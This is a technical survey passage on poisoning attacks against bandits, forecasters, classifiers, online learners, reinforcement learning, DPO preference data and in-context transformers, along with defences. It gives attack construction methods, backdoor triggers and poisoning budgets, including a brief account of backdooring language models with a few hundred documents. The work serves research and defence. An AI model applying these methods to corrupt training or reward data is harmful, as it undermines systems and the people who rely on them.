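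The attackers in these tests had small budgets. A corruption of 100 over a million rounds is at most 0.01 per cent of the possible total. In the synthetic test of Contextual ACE, the attacker falsified about 4,000 rewards to control ordinary LinUCB for a million rounds.

### Checking a sample of rewards

If an attacker can falsify every reward, no algorithm can learn from the rewards alone. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2021) therefore lets the learner make a limited number of checks of the true reward, in rounds it chooses. The paper studies bandits that ignore context.

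Their simplest method verifies every reward while the learner explores. Once it has identified the best arm with a chance of error of at most $1/T$, it shows only that arm and ignores all later rewards. This restores the normal logarithmic regret, however much the attacker falsifies. The expected number of checks is proportional to

$$\sum_{a\ne a_{\text{best}}}\frac{\log T}{\Delta_a^2},$$

where $\Delta_a$ is the gap between arm $a$ and the best arm. Rangi and colleagues prove that a number of checks proportional to $\log T$ is also necessary.

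The number of checks can be large even though it grows logarithmically. With 10 arms, a million rounds and gaps of 0.1, the formula gives about 12,000 checks, ignoring constants. With gaps of 0.02, which are more realistic for click rates, it gives about 310,000, or nearly a third of all rounds. A method that used the low variance of rare clicks could probably need fewer checks.

A site with a fixed budget of $B$ checks can't fully recover from an unlimited attacker if $B$ is a vanishing share of the $T$ rounds. In the worst case, its regret is at least proportional to $T\sqrt{K/B}$, where $K$ is the number of arms. If the attacker also has a limited budget, $C$, a version of BARBAR with verification has regret of about $\min\{C,\ T/\sqrt B\}$, leaving out the number of arms, constants and logarithms. With 10,000 checks over a million rounds, the second term is 10,000, so the checks improve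 the guarantee only if $C$ exceeds 10,000. This result requires the attacker to commit before seeing the learner's choice. Rangi and colleagues sketch a version for attackers who see the choice first, but it requires knowing $C$.

They suggest verifying rewards through a secure channel or an audit. The right one depends on the attack. A secure channel stops an intruder from changing rewards in transit, but it would also deliver a bot's click unaltered. Against click fraud, the site would need separate evidence that the visitor was genuine.

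### Monitoring for drift

A site can also compare recent rewards with older ones, which needs no extra data but works only if the older rewards are reliable. Suppose an article has long had a click rate of 5 per cent and an attacker starts to erase all its clicks. Without tampering, the chance of 180 displays in a row with no click is about 1 in 10,000, so the site could detect the attack quickly. In the earlier example with 20 articles, the attacker had to erase clicks for far longer than that.

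An attacker who lowers the recorded rate only from 5 to 3 per cent is harder to catch. If the alarm goes off when the rate is three standard errors from the baseline, the site needs about 1,100 displays for an even chance of detecting the drop.

New articles have no baseline for comparison, and readers lose interest in old ones even without an attack. An editor can therefore use an alarm or a sudden change in what other visitors see to decide where to look, but can't conclude from an alarm that the data are false. Tracing the source is a separate problem, and according to *Towards More Efficient, Robust, Instance-adaptive, and Generalizable Sequential Decision making* (2025), earlier robust linear bandits aren't designed to detect which users are sending corrupted data.

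### Defending a forecaster

A forecaster with a fixed model learns nothing from false inputs, so its defender has to limit how far an attacker can alter them. *Explicit Defense Actions Against Test-Set Attacks*, by Alfeld, Zhu and Barford (2017), treats this as a choice from a set of allowed actions. The defender doesn't know what forecast the attacker wants. For each action, the defender therefore works out the greatest loss that any attacker could still cause, then picks the action for which this is smallest:

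$$\min_{b\,\in\,\text{allowed actions}}\ \ \max_{\delta\,\in\,\text{changes still possible under }b}\ \text{loss}(\delta).$$

Suppose an attacker can change each of the shop's two demand figures by up to 1 in either direction, and the shop can audit only one of them. The shop measures the damage by the sum of squared changes to its three forecasts.

| Action | Worst attack | Damage |
| --- | --- | --- |
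| No audit | Monday +1, Tuesday −1 | 1.68 |
| Audit Monday | Tuesday ±1 | 0.60 |
| Audit Tuesday | Monday ±1 | 0.49 |

The shop should audit Tuesday. If it cared only about Wednesday's forecast, it should audit Monday instead, because Monday's figure has more weight in that forecast. In tests with autoregressive models of ten futures markets, the best defence reduced the defender's loss by 78 to 97 per cent.

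When the attacker alters the training series, the forecaster can fit the model with a robust loss such as the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. This caps the pull of any single error, but a large false value used as a feature still multiplies its row's effect on the fit.

The next table again uses the series 1, 1, 1, 1, whose true coefficient is 1, but with one value replaced by 11. The Huber loss is linear for errors above 0.5. In the last column, the weight of any row with a feature larger than 1 is also divided by that feature.

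| Series | Least squares | Huber loss | Huber loss with weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 1, 1, 11 | 4.33 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 1, 1, 11, 1 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 11, 1, 1, 1 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.75 |

The Huber loss works well when the false value is only a target. In the other two cases it does slightly worse than least squares, because it also caps the influence of errors on clean rows, which would otherwise pull the coefficient back towards 1. Giving less weight to rows with large features repairs most of the damage, much as confidence weighting does in a bandit.

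The cap and the weights offer little protection against many small changes. In Alfeld, Vartanian and colleagues' attack on training series, the changes could be far smaller than the noise in the data, so a robust fit would treat almost all of the altered values as genuine.

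## Which lessons carry over to classifiers?

The reward attack on a news site's log also works on a simple kind of classifier, because both learners use ridge regression. The classifier fits it to inputs and labels instead of contexts and rewards. The labels are +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the classifier chooses a class by the sign of its prediction. According to *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020), least squares works quite well for classification in practice, though it may seem an odd choice.

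### From rewards to labels

Stack the training inputs as the rows of $X$ and the labels in a vector $y$, with $V = X^\top X+\lambda I$ as before. The prediction for a new input $x$ is

$$x^\top V^{-1}X^\top y = w^\top y,\qquad w = XV^{-1}x.$$

This $w$ is the influence vector from the reward attack, with labels in place of rewards.

Suppose there are three training points, all with feature 1 and label −1, and $\lambda=1$. Then $V=4$, and the prediction for a new input with feature 1 is $-3/4=-0.75$. Each label has an influence of 1/4, and a flip from −1 to +1 changes the label by 2, so each flip adds 0.5 to the prediction. One flip raises it to −0.25, and a second raises it to +0.25, which changes the predicted class.

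The bandit compares several arms, each with its own regression and exploration bonus. A two-class classifier compares one prediction with zero, so the attacker's quadratic program has a single constraint. A defender can use the same formula. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* describes a classifier that randomises its training labels and reports, with each prediction, a number of label flips that cannot change it.

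### How gradients replace the two-level problem

If the attacker changes features instead of labels, the fitted coefficients are no longer linear in the changes. But the attacker can still work out the effect of a small change without retraining the model for every candidate. At the end of training, the slope of the learner's loss $L$ is zero:

$$\nabla_\theta L(D,\hat\theta)=0.$$

If the data $D$ change slightly, the coefficients $\hat\theta$ must move so that the slope stays at zero. Differentiating this condition gives

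$$\frac{\partial\hat\theta}{\partial D}=-\left(\nabla_\theta^2L\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial}{\partial D}\nabla_\theta L.$$

With this derivative, the attacker can search in small steps, as in the attack on training series.

In the three-point example, the formula gives a rate of 0.25 for each label, as before, and 0.125 for each feature. Raising one feature from 1 to 1.1 should raise the prediction by about 0.0125, and the actual increase is 0.0137.

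However, the attacker's problem is not convex, even though the learner's always is, so following the gradient can lead the attacker the wrong way. If one of the three features is $z$ and all labels stay at −1, the prediction for an input with feature 1 is $-(z+2)/(z^2+3)$. An attacker who starts at $z=1$ and follows the gradient keeps raising $z$, which moves the prediction toward zero but never makes it positive. The best attack is in the opposite direction, at $z\approx-4.6$, where the prediction is about +0.11.

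### Three uses of the method

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, used gradients against a classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible margin. Only training points on the margin, inside it or on the wrong side of the boundary affect the result. The attack adds one false point:

1. The attacker copies a training image from one class and gives it the other class's label.
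2. The attacker trains the classifier with this image included.
3. The attacker calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the loss on a separate set of images.
4. The attacker changes the pixels slightly to raise that loss, then retrains and repeats.

In the runs the paper shows, a single false image raised the error rate of a classifier trained on 100 images of handwritten digits from 2–5 per cent to 15–20 per cent. The attacker made the false image by altering the pixels of a mislabelled copy, which did much less damage before it was altered. Results varied widely between runs, which Biggio and colleagues attribute to the small datasets.

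Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, generalised the method to any learner with a suitably smooth, convex training problem, as long as the attacker can change the data gradually. Flipping labels is not a gradual change, and they left it to future work. In one test, the attacker wanted a spam filter to ignore the word "credit". The attack made the word rarer in spam and more common in normal emails, which took about 40 per cent less effort than removing it from every email.

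Their clearest example is a linear regression on the number of days that Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen each year from 1900 to 2000. The true trend is a fall of about 0.1 days a year, and the attacker wants to hide it by changing the recorded days. As with rewards, the solution is exact, but it depends on how the attacker measures cost:

| Cost to minimise | Best attack | Total change |
| --- | --- | --- |
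| Sum of squared changes | Change every year, by at most 5 days | About 255 days |
| Sum of absolute changes | Add about 172 days to the last year | About 172 days |

The day counts follow from the rounded trend. An analyst would notice the second attack at once, although its total change is smaller.

Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, added false records to regression data and optimised their features and target values together, whereas earlier attacks on classifiers had fixed the false label at the start. On house prices, the best attack of this kind caused 6.8 times as much error as an attack adapted from classifiers. When false records made up 20 per cent of the data for a model that recommends doses of the blood thinner warfarin, the dose changed by at least 139 per cent for half of the patients. At 8 per cent, half of the doses changed by about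 75 per cent.

False records computed from a substitute dataset usually worked about as well as those computed from the real training data, with exceptions on house prices. Jagielski and colleagues also found that the Huber loss sometimes did worse than no defence. Their own defence, TRIM, repeatedly refits the model to the records with the smallest errors. It usually kept the error within 1 per cent of the clean model's, but the defender has to specify how many records are false.

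### Where the attacker's problem stays convex

| What the attacker changes | Learner | How to find the attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target values, by any amount | Least squares or ridge regression | Exact convex program |
| Labels, to change one prediction | Least-squares classifier | Rank the flips by influence |
| Labels, to cause as many errors as possible | Most classifiers | Search over combinations of flips |
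| Features | Ridge regression, logistic regression or support vector machine | Gradients, usually without a guarantee of the best attack |
| Any training data | Neural network | Approximate gradients |

There are exceptions. Mei and Zhu report a proof that one version of their feature attack on support vector machines is convex.

For the third row, *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (2018) uses a greedy search that repeatedly flips the label whose flip causes the most errors. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 labels to flip from 100 training points. The greedy search needs at most 955 training runs but may miss the best combination.

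In the last row, the learner's training problem is no longer convex. Training may therefore not reach the lowest loss, and the condition that the slope is zero no longer identifies a single model.

### What does not carry over from bandits

Online attacks on bandits require less manipulation per round over time because the bandit stops choosing the rival arms. Ma and colleagues point out that a classifier's predictions do not affect which data it collects. An attacker therefore has to flip more labels as the training set grows. If the three training points become 300 identical ones, the attacker has to flip 151 labels instead of two, and with 30,000 points, 15,001.

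The share can still shrink for other reasons, such as noisy labels or a trigger that never occurs in clean data, as in the language-model experiments. To see the effect of noisy labels, suppose 10,000 training points have the same features and their labels come from fair coin flips. One label will typically lead by about 100. An attacker who knows the true label of the next test example can change 100 labels, or 1 per cent, and make the classifier predict the opposite about 98 per cent of the time. Without an attack, the classifier would be wrong half the time.

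*Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) shows that when no available rule fits the data perfectly, an attacker who controls about $1/\sqrt n$ of the $n$ training records can make any deterministic learner wrong nearly every time. A deterministic learner always produces the same model from the same data. With a million records, the attacker needs to control about 1,000, ignoring constants. This is a worst case, because the attacker must see both the training data and the test example in advance.

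The exploration bonus has no counterpart in a classifier either. In a bandit with yes-or-no rewards, the bonus can keep a new article ranked above an older one, whatever rewards the attacker enters for the older one. In a two-class least-squares classifier, flipping every label reverses the sign of every prediction, so the attacker can always change a nonzero prediction, and only the minimum number of flips is left to find.

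An attacker can also usually change one label or feature in a classifier's training data without altering any other row, whereas a value in a time series enters several rows. But the classifier fits one set of coefficients to all its rows, while a bandit usually fits a separate set for each arm. In the three-point example, two flips change the coefficient from −0.75 to +0.25, which reverses the prediction for every input except zero.

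### Targeted attacks on deep classifiers

*Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests attacks that make a neural network misclassify one particular image. The attacker knows the training data and the network's design, and faintly alters some training images but not their labels. The main attack, gradient matching, chooses changes so that training on the altered images updates the network's weights in the same direction as training on the target image with a false label would.

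The experiment used ResNet-18, a common image classifier, and CIFAR-10, a dataset with 50,000 training images in ten classes. With 1 per cent of the training images poisoned, attacks on 100 pictures of planes succeeded 79 per cent of the time. Success varied widely with the image and the false class. For about 59 per cent of the combinations, the attack succeeded in all eight trials, while for 17 per cent it succeeded in fewer than 40 per cent of trials.

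Xu and colleagues trained 100 clean models and recorded how often they classified each image correctly during training, to predict which images are vulnerable. For planes, the attack succeeded 47 per cent of the time on the images the models got right most often and 94 per cent of the time on those they got right least often. The second figure may be inflated, because clean models already assigned some of those images to the attacker's class. A model's confidence at the end of training did not predict which images were vulnerable.

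For dogs, which are easier to attack, the difference appears when the attacker has fewer images:

| Poisoned images | Success on consistently classified dogs | Success on inconsistently classified dogs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 500 (1%) | 96% | 99% |
| 250 (0.5%) | 74% | 96% |
| 125 (0.25%) | 59% | 95% |
| 50 (0.1%) | 26% | 66% |

These are white-box results. Xu and colleagues note that attacks built on a substitute model are much less successful. Their way of ranking images also failed on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, possibly because the network had too few images of each class to learn from.

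### Backdoors in classifiers

In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) compared random label flips with a backdoor on two sets of small greyscale images. They tested two linear classifiers and a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Flipping 5 to 20 per cent of the labels lowered the linear classifiers' accuracy by 2 to 7 percentage points and the forest's by less than 1. For the backdoor, they added a small white square to some training images and changed their labels to one target class. With 5 per cent of the training images poisoned, the classifiers assigned at least 96.7 per cent of test images from other classes to the target class when the square was added. Accuracy on clean images fell by less than 1 percentage point.

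The forest withstood random flips but not the backdoor, so resistance to one attack doesn't imply resistance to the other. Deep classifiers are also vulnerable to backdoors, but the share of data that must be poisoned depends heavily on the method. *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* (2026) tests ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. *IU* (2026) covers backdoors with a separate trigger for each class. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) includes two attacks, SIG and CL, that leave the labels correct.

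| Backdoor | Poisoned share | Success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compression attack on ResNet-18 | 2% of all images | 98.9% |
| IU | 0.16% of all images, or two per class | 72.0% |
| Univ, an earlier method | 0.16% of all images | 0.4% |
| SIG | 10% of the target class | 48.2% |
| CL | 10% of the target class | 1.8% |

IU and Univ both reach about 93 to 94 per cent success at higher poisoning rates, so a backdoor that fails at a low rate may only need a better design. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* defends against backdoors by using an extra branch of the network to absorb them, which reduced attack success to nearly zero in most of the tests.

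### Do linear models predict these results?

Theory for linear models is a useful but imperfect guide to which targets are harder to induce. Xu and colleagues took a lower limit on the share of training data an attacker must poison, first proved for two-class linear models, and adapted it to neural networks. For each true class, they compared the hardest false class to induce with the easiest. The limit was higher for the hardest class in eight of ten cases, though it varied greatly between images.

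Linear models are less reliable for predicting how much poison a backdoor needs. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) analyses a trigger that shifts an input by a distance $\alpha$, in a dataset where the attacker poisons a share $\pi$ of one class. In a linear model, the poison creates a weight proportional to $\pi\alpha$, and the trigger multiplies this weight by $\alpha$, so the effect is proportional to $\pi\alpha^2$. If the model can also learn a squared feature, the poison creates a weight on that feature proportional to $\pi\alpha^2$, and the trigger multiplies it by $\alpha^2$, so the effect is proportional to $\pi\alpha^4$.

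With a hundredth of the poison, an attacker needs a trigger 10 times as strong against a linear model, but only about 3.2 times as strong against a model with a squared feature. In a test based on handwritten digits, with 1 per cent of one class poisoned, the same trigger succeeded 15 per cent of the time against the linear model and 97 per cent of the time against the model with a squared feature. An audit based on a linear model could therefore greatly underestimate the risk. The exact theory covers only a single artificial neuron whose feature already points in the best direction for detecting the trigger, but attacks on full networks that learned their own features also worked with weaker triggers than attacks on networks with fixed features.

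Seddik and Seddik see their result as a possible explanation for why 250 documents were enough to poison language models of very different sizes, but it explains only part of that finding. The poisoned share of the training data fell by a factor of about 22 from the smallest model to the largest. By their formula, the trigger would have had to become 2.2 times as strong to compensate, compared with 4.7 times for a linear model, but its strength stayed the same.

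The ridge regression that Clarke and colleagues proposed for language models is also linear, but there the number of poisoned examples matters and their share hardly does. This is probably because the trigger never occurs in the clean data. In Seddik and Seddik's model, clean inputs vary in the direction of the trigger, so more clean data dilutes the poison. The white square that Khan and Abusaqer used is closer to the ridge example, at least for handwritten digits, which rarely reach the corner of the image. This may be why it worked so well even on linear classifiers.

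## Which lessons carry over to other learners that update on a stream?

Most of the classifiers in the previous section trained once on a stored dataset. Others, such as Gmail's spam filter, keep updating as new examples arrive, and so do many programs that control robots or play games. Attacks on bandits showed that an attacker can steer a running learner with small changes to its data, that some targets can't be reached with small changes, and that large early changes can reduce the changes needed later. Each finding holds for some of these other learners, but not all.

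### Online classification

An online classifier keeps a set of weights and adjusts them slightly after each example. For logistic regression with a single feature $x$ and a label $y$ of +1 or −1, the update is

$$w_{t+1}=w_t+\eta_t\left(\frac{y_tx_t}{1+e^{y_tw_tx_t}}-\lambda w_t\right).$$

The learning rate $\eta_t$ sets the size of the step, and $\lambda$ sets the pull towards zero. The fraction is largest when the model is confidently wrong, which helps the attacker. With $w=1$, $\eta=0.1$ and no pull towards zero, a clean example with $x=1$ and $y=+1$ raises the weight by 0.027. If an attacker changes that example's feature to −1, the weight falls by 0.073 instead, so one poisoned example cancels almost three clean ones.

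In *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, Wang and Chaudhuri (2018) consider an attacker who knows the whole stream in advance and can change a limited number of examples, with every feature between −1 and 1. The attacker may target only the final model, for example when a developer trains on a stream and then deploys the result, or the model at every step, for example when a tool keeps predicting share prices while it learns.

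The order of the data matters here, whereas ridge regression gives the same estimate in any order. Each later update multiplies the effect of a false example by

$$1-\eta_t\big(\lambda+x_t^2\,p_t(1-p_t)\big),$$

where $p_t$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. With $\eta=0.1$, $\lambda=0.4$, features of ±1 and $p_t(1-p_t)$ around 0.2, this factor is 0.94, and half the effect is gone after 11 examples. False examples then do most damage to the final model if they come last. But if the learning rate falls as $0.25/t$, the first of 400 examples has about 170 times as much influence on the final model as the last one, because the later steps are too small to correct it.

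Two of the attacks that Wang and Chaudhuri tested search for the best positions in the stream. They mostly chose these:

| Learning rate | Goal: the final model | Goal: the model at every step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constant | End | Start, or spread out |
| Falls as $1/\sqrt t$ | End | Start, or spread out |
| Falls as $1/t$ | Start | Start |

The tests used streams of 400 examples from four datasets, on which the unattacked classifiers were more than 90 per cent accurate. On all but the simplest dataset, attacks that took account of the order of the examples did more damage than label flips or an attack designed for stored data. When the attacker wanted to affect the classifier at every step, the best method was usually to falsify a block of examples at the start and then more at regular intervals. Learners whose learning rate fell as $1/t$ were the most vulnerable. Wang and Chaudhuri therefore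 recommend methods in which no model depends heavily on a few examples, such as averaging the weights over the second half of the stream, but they did not test this defence.

How many examples an attacker must falsify to steer the learner depends on the goal. Suppose every honest example has $x=1$ and $y=+1$, and the attacker wants a negative weight. With the constant rate above, the weight settles at about 0.8, and 11 false examples at the end of the stream make it negative, whether the stream has 400 examples or four million. To keep the weight negative throughout, the attacker has to falsify about half the stream, because when the weight is zero, an honest example raises it by $\eta/2$ and no permitted false example can lower it by more than that. Unlike a bandit, the classifier keeps receiving honest examples whatever it predicts.

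The test of which bandit arms an attacker can promote has a counterpart for defences. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) calls a defence weak if a simple attack reaches its target with few false examples, and strong if no number of false examples is enough. In the one-feature example, a filter that accepts only examples whose feature and label have the same sign is strong. No accepted example can make the weight negative, but a defender who could write this filter would already know how to classify the data.

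### Planning without knowing the future

A real attacker rarely knows which examples will come next. *Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, 2019) assumes that the attacker sees each example as it arrives, changes it and passes it on. The attacker also knows the learner's current model and update rule. The attacker's penalty in each round combines the size of the change with the model's distance from the attacker's target.

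Poisoning a learner that updates on a stream is a control problem, like attacking a forecaster by pushing the quantity it observes. In the forecasting case, the system was linear and the attacker could calculate the best rule exactly. A stream learner's updates are usually nonlinear, so the attacker samples a plausible future from the data seen so far, plans a sequence of changes, makes only the first, and then plans again.

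In one test, the learner was a clustering algorithm with two centres, which started at −2 and +2. Each new point moved the nearer centre about a hundredth of the way towards itself. The true clusters were around −1 and +1, but the attacker wanted the centres at −3 and +3. The table gives the total cost over 500 rounds, with later rounds weighted less.

| Attacker | Total cost |
| --- | --- |
| None | 3,643 |
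| Greedy, considers only the current round | 3,372 |
| Plans 100 rounds ahead | 1,265 |
| Knows all future data | 1,256 |

The greedy attacker achieves almost nothing because one point hardly moves a centre. If a centre is at 2 and a point arrives at 1, the greedy attacker moves the point only to about 1.1, and the centre still drifts inwards. The planner makes large changes at first because a centre that has moved outwards stays there for many rounds. Knowing the future would have improved the planner's result by less than 1 per cent.

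Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern on ten streams of real data, five for classification and five for clustering. The planner matched the attacker who knew the future on the seven streams where it looked 80 rounds ahead. On the other three, it looked only 20 rounds ahead because computing time was limited, and it did worse than an attack policy trained once in advance on 1,000 earlier examples. On several streams, the planning attackers did worse than the greedy one for the first 50 rounds and much better afterwards.

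Planning ahead therefore helps at least as much here as against UCB, where a few large early reductions in reward kept the learner from pulling a rival arm. But the total change the attacker must make still grows linearly with the length of the stream, because holding a centre near 3 requires moving each point that arrives around 1 by almost 2.

### Reinforcement learning from a stored log

In reinforcement learning, an action brings a reward and also influences the next situation, or state. A news site's choice of article is usually modelled as having no effect on who visits next, but a robot's step changes where it stands. The standard model is a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The learner looks for a policy, a rule that picks an action in each state. It does so by estimating the long-term value of each action $a$ in each state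 $s$:

$$Q(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbf{E}_P\Big[\max_b\,Q(s_{\text{next}},b)\Big].$$

$R$ is the immediate reward, and the discount $\gamma < 1$ makes later rewards count for less. $\mathbf{E}_P$ is the average over possible next states, weighted by the probability $P$ that each one follows from $s$ and $a$.

*Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2019) extends the offline attack on a news site's log to this setting. The learner estimates $R$ and $P$ from a log and then calculates the best policy. The attacker knows the log and the method, changes only the rewards, and wants the learner to adopt a target policy. The formula for $Q$ contains a maximum, which is not linear. But if the attack succeeds, the target action is the best action in every state, so the attacker can replace the maximum with the value of that action. All the constraints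 are then linear, and the smallest edit is again the solution of a convex program.

The paper's smallest example has two states, A and B. Staying in a state gives a reward of 1, moving to the other gives 0, and the discount factor is $\gamma=0.9$. The log contains each of the four state-action pairs once. The attacker wants the learner always to move, with the long-term value of moving exceeding that of staying by a margin of 1.

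| Action, in either state | True reward | True value | False reward | Value after the attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stay | 1 | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Move | 0 | 9 | 1 | 10 |

The attacker changes all four rewards by 1, for a total change of 2, measured as the square root of the sum of squares. If the margin were tiny, changes of just over 0.5 would be enough.

If rewards can take any value and every action appears in the log for every state, the attacker can impose any policy. In Ma and colleagues' proof, the attacker chooses values that favour the target actions, then solves for the rewards that produce them. As with the news site, a longer log requires more total change to falsify. The sum of absolute changes grows at most in proportion to the number of records, and at least in proportion to the number of records for the rarest combination of state and action.

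Long-term planning can make the attack cheaper, because a small change to a reward that the learner expects at every step adds up. With $\gamma=0.9$, it counts ten times. This may help explain the low costs in the larger tests:

| Task | Size of the edit | Size of the true rewards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grid with walls, different route to the same goal | 2.64 | 21.61 |
| Grid with two goals, attacker prefers the farther one | 0.38 | 11.09 |
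| Simulated vehicle, different destination | 0.73 | 112.94 |

The vehicle's log had 400 records, so the typical change was about 0.04, compared with typical rewards of 5.6. But the attacker in this test could not choose just any target policy. The learner always fits a quadratic loss and steers by a linear rule, so a target is feasible only if some permitted loss makes it the best policy.

### Which policies can an attacker impose cheaply?

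The online version of this question has an answer similar to the one for linear bandits. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* studies learners that play many episodes of a fixed number of steps. Rewards and transitions are linear in the features of each state and action, with shared coefficients. The attacker alters rewards during learning and wants the learner to follow a target policy in all but a vanishing share of episodes, while the total amount of alteration stays sublinear in the number of episodes.

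The test is again whether false coefficients can put the target ahead by a positive margin without changing the target's own rewards. With one step per episode, this is the test for linear bandits. With more steps, the attacker has to compare long-term values in every state that the target policy visits. If no positive margin exists, the ordinary learner LSVI-UCB, a multi-step relative of LinUCB, resists every attack whose total tampering grows sublinearly.

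Whether an attack can succeed can depend on which states the target policy visits, even when the attacker can change every reward separately. Suppose an episode has two steps and rewards must lie between 0 and 1. The target action gives a reward of 0.5 and leads to state L, which gives 0.2. A rival action leads to state M, which gives 0.9. If the target policy never reaches M, the attacker can set the rewards there to 0, because a successful attack keeps the learner away from M. The rival action then appears to be worth 0 and the target action 0.7.

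Now suppose the target action leads to M one time in ten. The learner keeps seeing M's uncorrupted reward in a tenth of all episodes, and erasing it each time would require a fixed average amount of corruption per episode. The target is worth $0.5+0.9\times0.2+0.1\times0.9=0.77$, but the rival looks worth at least 0.9 even if the attacker reduces its immediate reward to 0. An attack therefore can't succeed unless its total corruption grows in proportion to the number of episodes. In a bandit, uncorrupted rewards from the target can protect a rival only if the two actions share coefficients, but here they can also protect it if both actions can lead to the same later state.

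The researchers tried the test on three simulated nonlinear control tasks, after training a neural network to find features that make the tasks approximately linear. For each prediction, they collected 100 linear approximations per task and ran the attack for up to 20,000 episodes.

| Task | What the attacker wants | Attack succeeded when predicted to succeed | Attack failed when predicted to fail |
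| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half-Cheetah | The robot runs backwards | 100% | 91% |
| MountainCar | The car climbs the opposite hill | 98% | 88% |
| Pendulum | The pendulum stays at a right angle | 97% | 93% |

The predictions were good, but the same task was vulnerable in some runs and robust in others because the network learned different features each time. Robustness here depends on the features as well as the task, so a developer could not assume that a safe task would stay safe after retraining the features.

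An attacker who doesn't know the environment can estimate it during a first stage of about $\sqrt T$ episodes. The total attack cost then grows at most roughly as $T^{3/4}$, the same rate as for the two-stage attack on linear bandits. This guarantee holds only if the first stage makes the target policy look best, and failure there does not prove that every attack would fail.

### Flipped human preferences

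Yang and colleagues target direct preference optimisation, which adjusts a language model from comparisons between two answers without first fitting a separate reward model. Their attacker flips stored human preferences.

To see why each flip shifts the training by a fixed vector, let $d$ be the difference between the features of the preferred answer and those of the other one, and let $p$ be the probability that the model gives to the recorded choice. In a log-linear model, where fixed features determine the probabilities, the comparison pulls the coefficients in the direction of $d$ with strength $\beta(1-p)$, where $\beta$ is a constant of the training method. After a flip, it pulls in the opposite direction with strength $\beta p$. The total difference is

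$$\beta(1-p)\,d+\beta p\,d=\beta d,$$

whatever $p$ is. The attacker calculates how strongly the honest data would pull the model away from the target policy, and then looks for flips whose vectors cancel that pull. No trial training runs are necessary, though the search for the smallest set of flips is still hard.

Each flip can cancel a pull of at most $2\beta$, so the attacker needs at least as many flips as the length of the total pull divided by $2\beta$. The total pull is a sum over all comparisons. For a fixed target and more data of the same kind, both the pull and the minimum number of flips grow in proportion to the number of comparisons. An attacker therefore can't steer this learner with as little tampering as an online bandit. Yang and colleagues cite a similar result for attackers who add false comparisons, where the number added must also grow in proportion to the dataset.

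They also give conditions under which no attack with a given number of flips can work. These conditions depend on how closely the vectors align. If the pull is ten times as long as any one vector, ten flips may be enough when all the vectors are parallel, but the attacker needs at least 100 when they are at right angles to each other. A developer could use such a condition to certify a dataset against a small number of flips, though only for one target policy at a time.

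Yang and colleagues tested two search methods on 50 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. One uses lattice reduction, a technique from number theory, and the other is a greedy search that repeatedly picks the flip that best matches the remaining pull. They planted seven flips, calculated the pull those flips would cancel, and tested whether each method could find them. Both found all seven, the greedy search in 0.0001 seconds and the lattice method in 0.7. Training on the flipped data moved the policy 0.224 from the clean one, while the attacked policies in tests on this dataset ended up about 0.012 from the target.

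The test guarantees that a solution exists, so it doesn't show how often an attacker could impose the policy they want. The seven flips also affected 14 per cent of the data. In a full language model, training changes the features too, and the effect of a flip generally depends on the current weights, so the exact calculation would be only an approximation.

### Transformers that learn from their context

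A transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, can learn a bandit task without changing its weights. The decision-pretrained transformer trains on many bandit problems to predict the best arm from a record of past choices and rewards. On a new problem, it starts with an empty record and improves as the record grows. Because its weights are fixed, false rewards in the record are a deployment-time attack on the network. They still mislead its learning from the record, just as they would mislead UCB.

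*Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović, 2026) trains the network together with its attackers. In each round, the attackers learn to reduce the network's true reward, and the network learns to predict the best arm from the falsified records. This requires training problems in which the best arm is known.

The main tests ran for 500 steps with five arms and no contexts, and average rewards were between 0 and 1. The attacker could falsify each reward only with a fixed probability. An adaptive attacker, itself a transformer, chose the false rewards based on the record so far. The table gives regret for a standard network and for one trained against adaptive attackers. Choosing arms at random would give a regret of about 167.

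| Chance of falsifying a reward | Standard, attacked | Trained, attacked | Standard, no attack | Trained, no attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 60.2 | 21.5 | 12.1 | 16.7 |
| 20% | 71.3 | 26.6 | 12.1 | 18.8 |
| 40% | 97.9 | 37.1 | 12.1 | 21.3 |

The attackers in this table had learned to mislead the trained network, so an attacker designed for the standard network might damage that network even more. The loss of performance without an attack is uncertain because the trained network's results varied widely between runs.

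The protection depends on the kind of attacker the network is trained against. A network trained against attackers who shift each arm's reward by a fixed amount had a regret of 22.8 against that kind of attack at the 40 per cent level, but 88.1 against an adaptive one. Training against small shifts also helped against larger ones. When Sasnauskas and colleagues tripled the attacker's budget after training, the adversarially trained network had a regret of 28.5, compared with 63.5 for the standard network.

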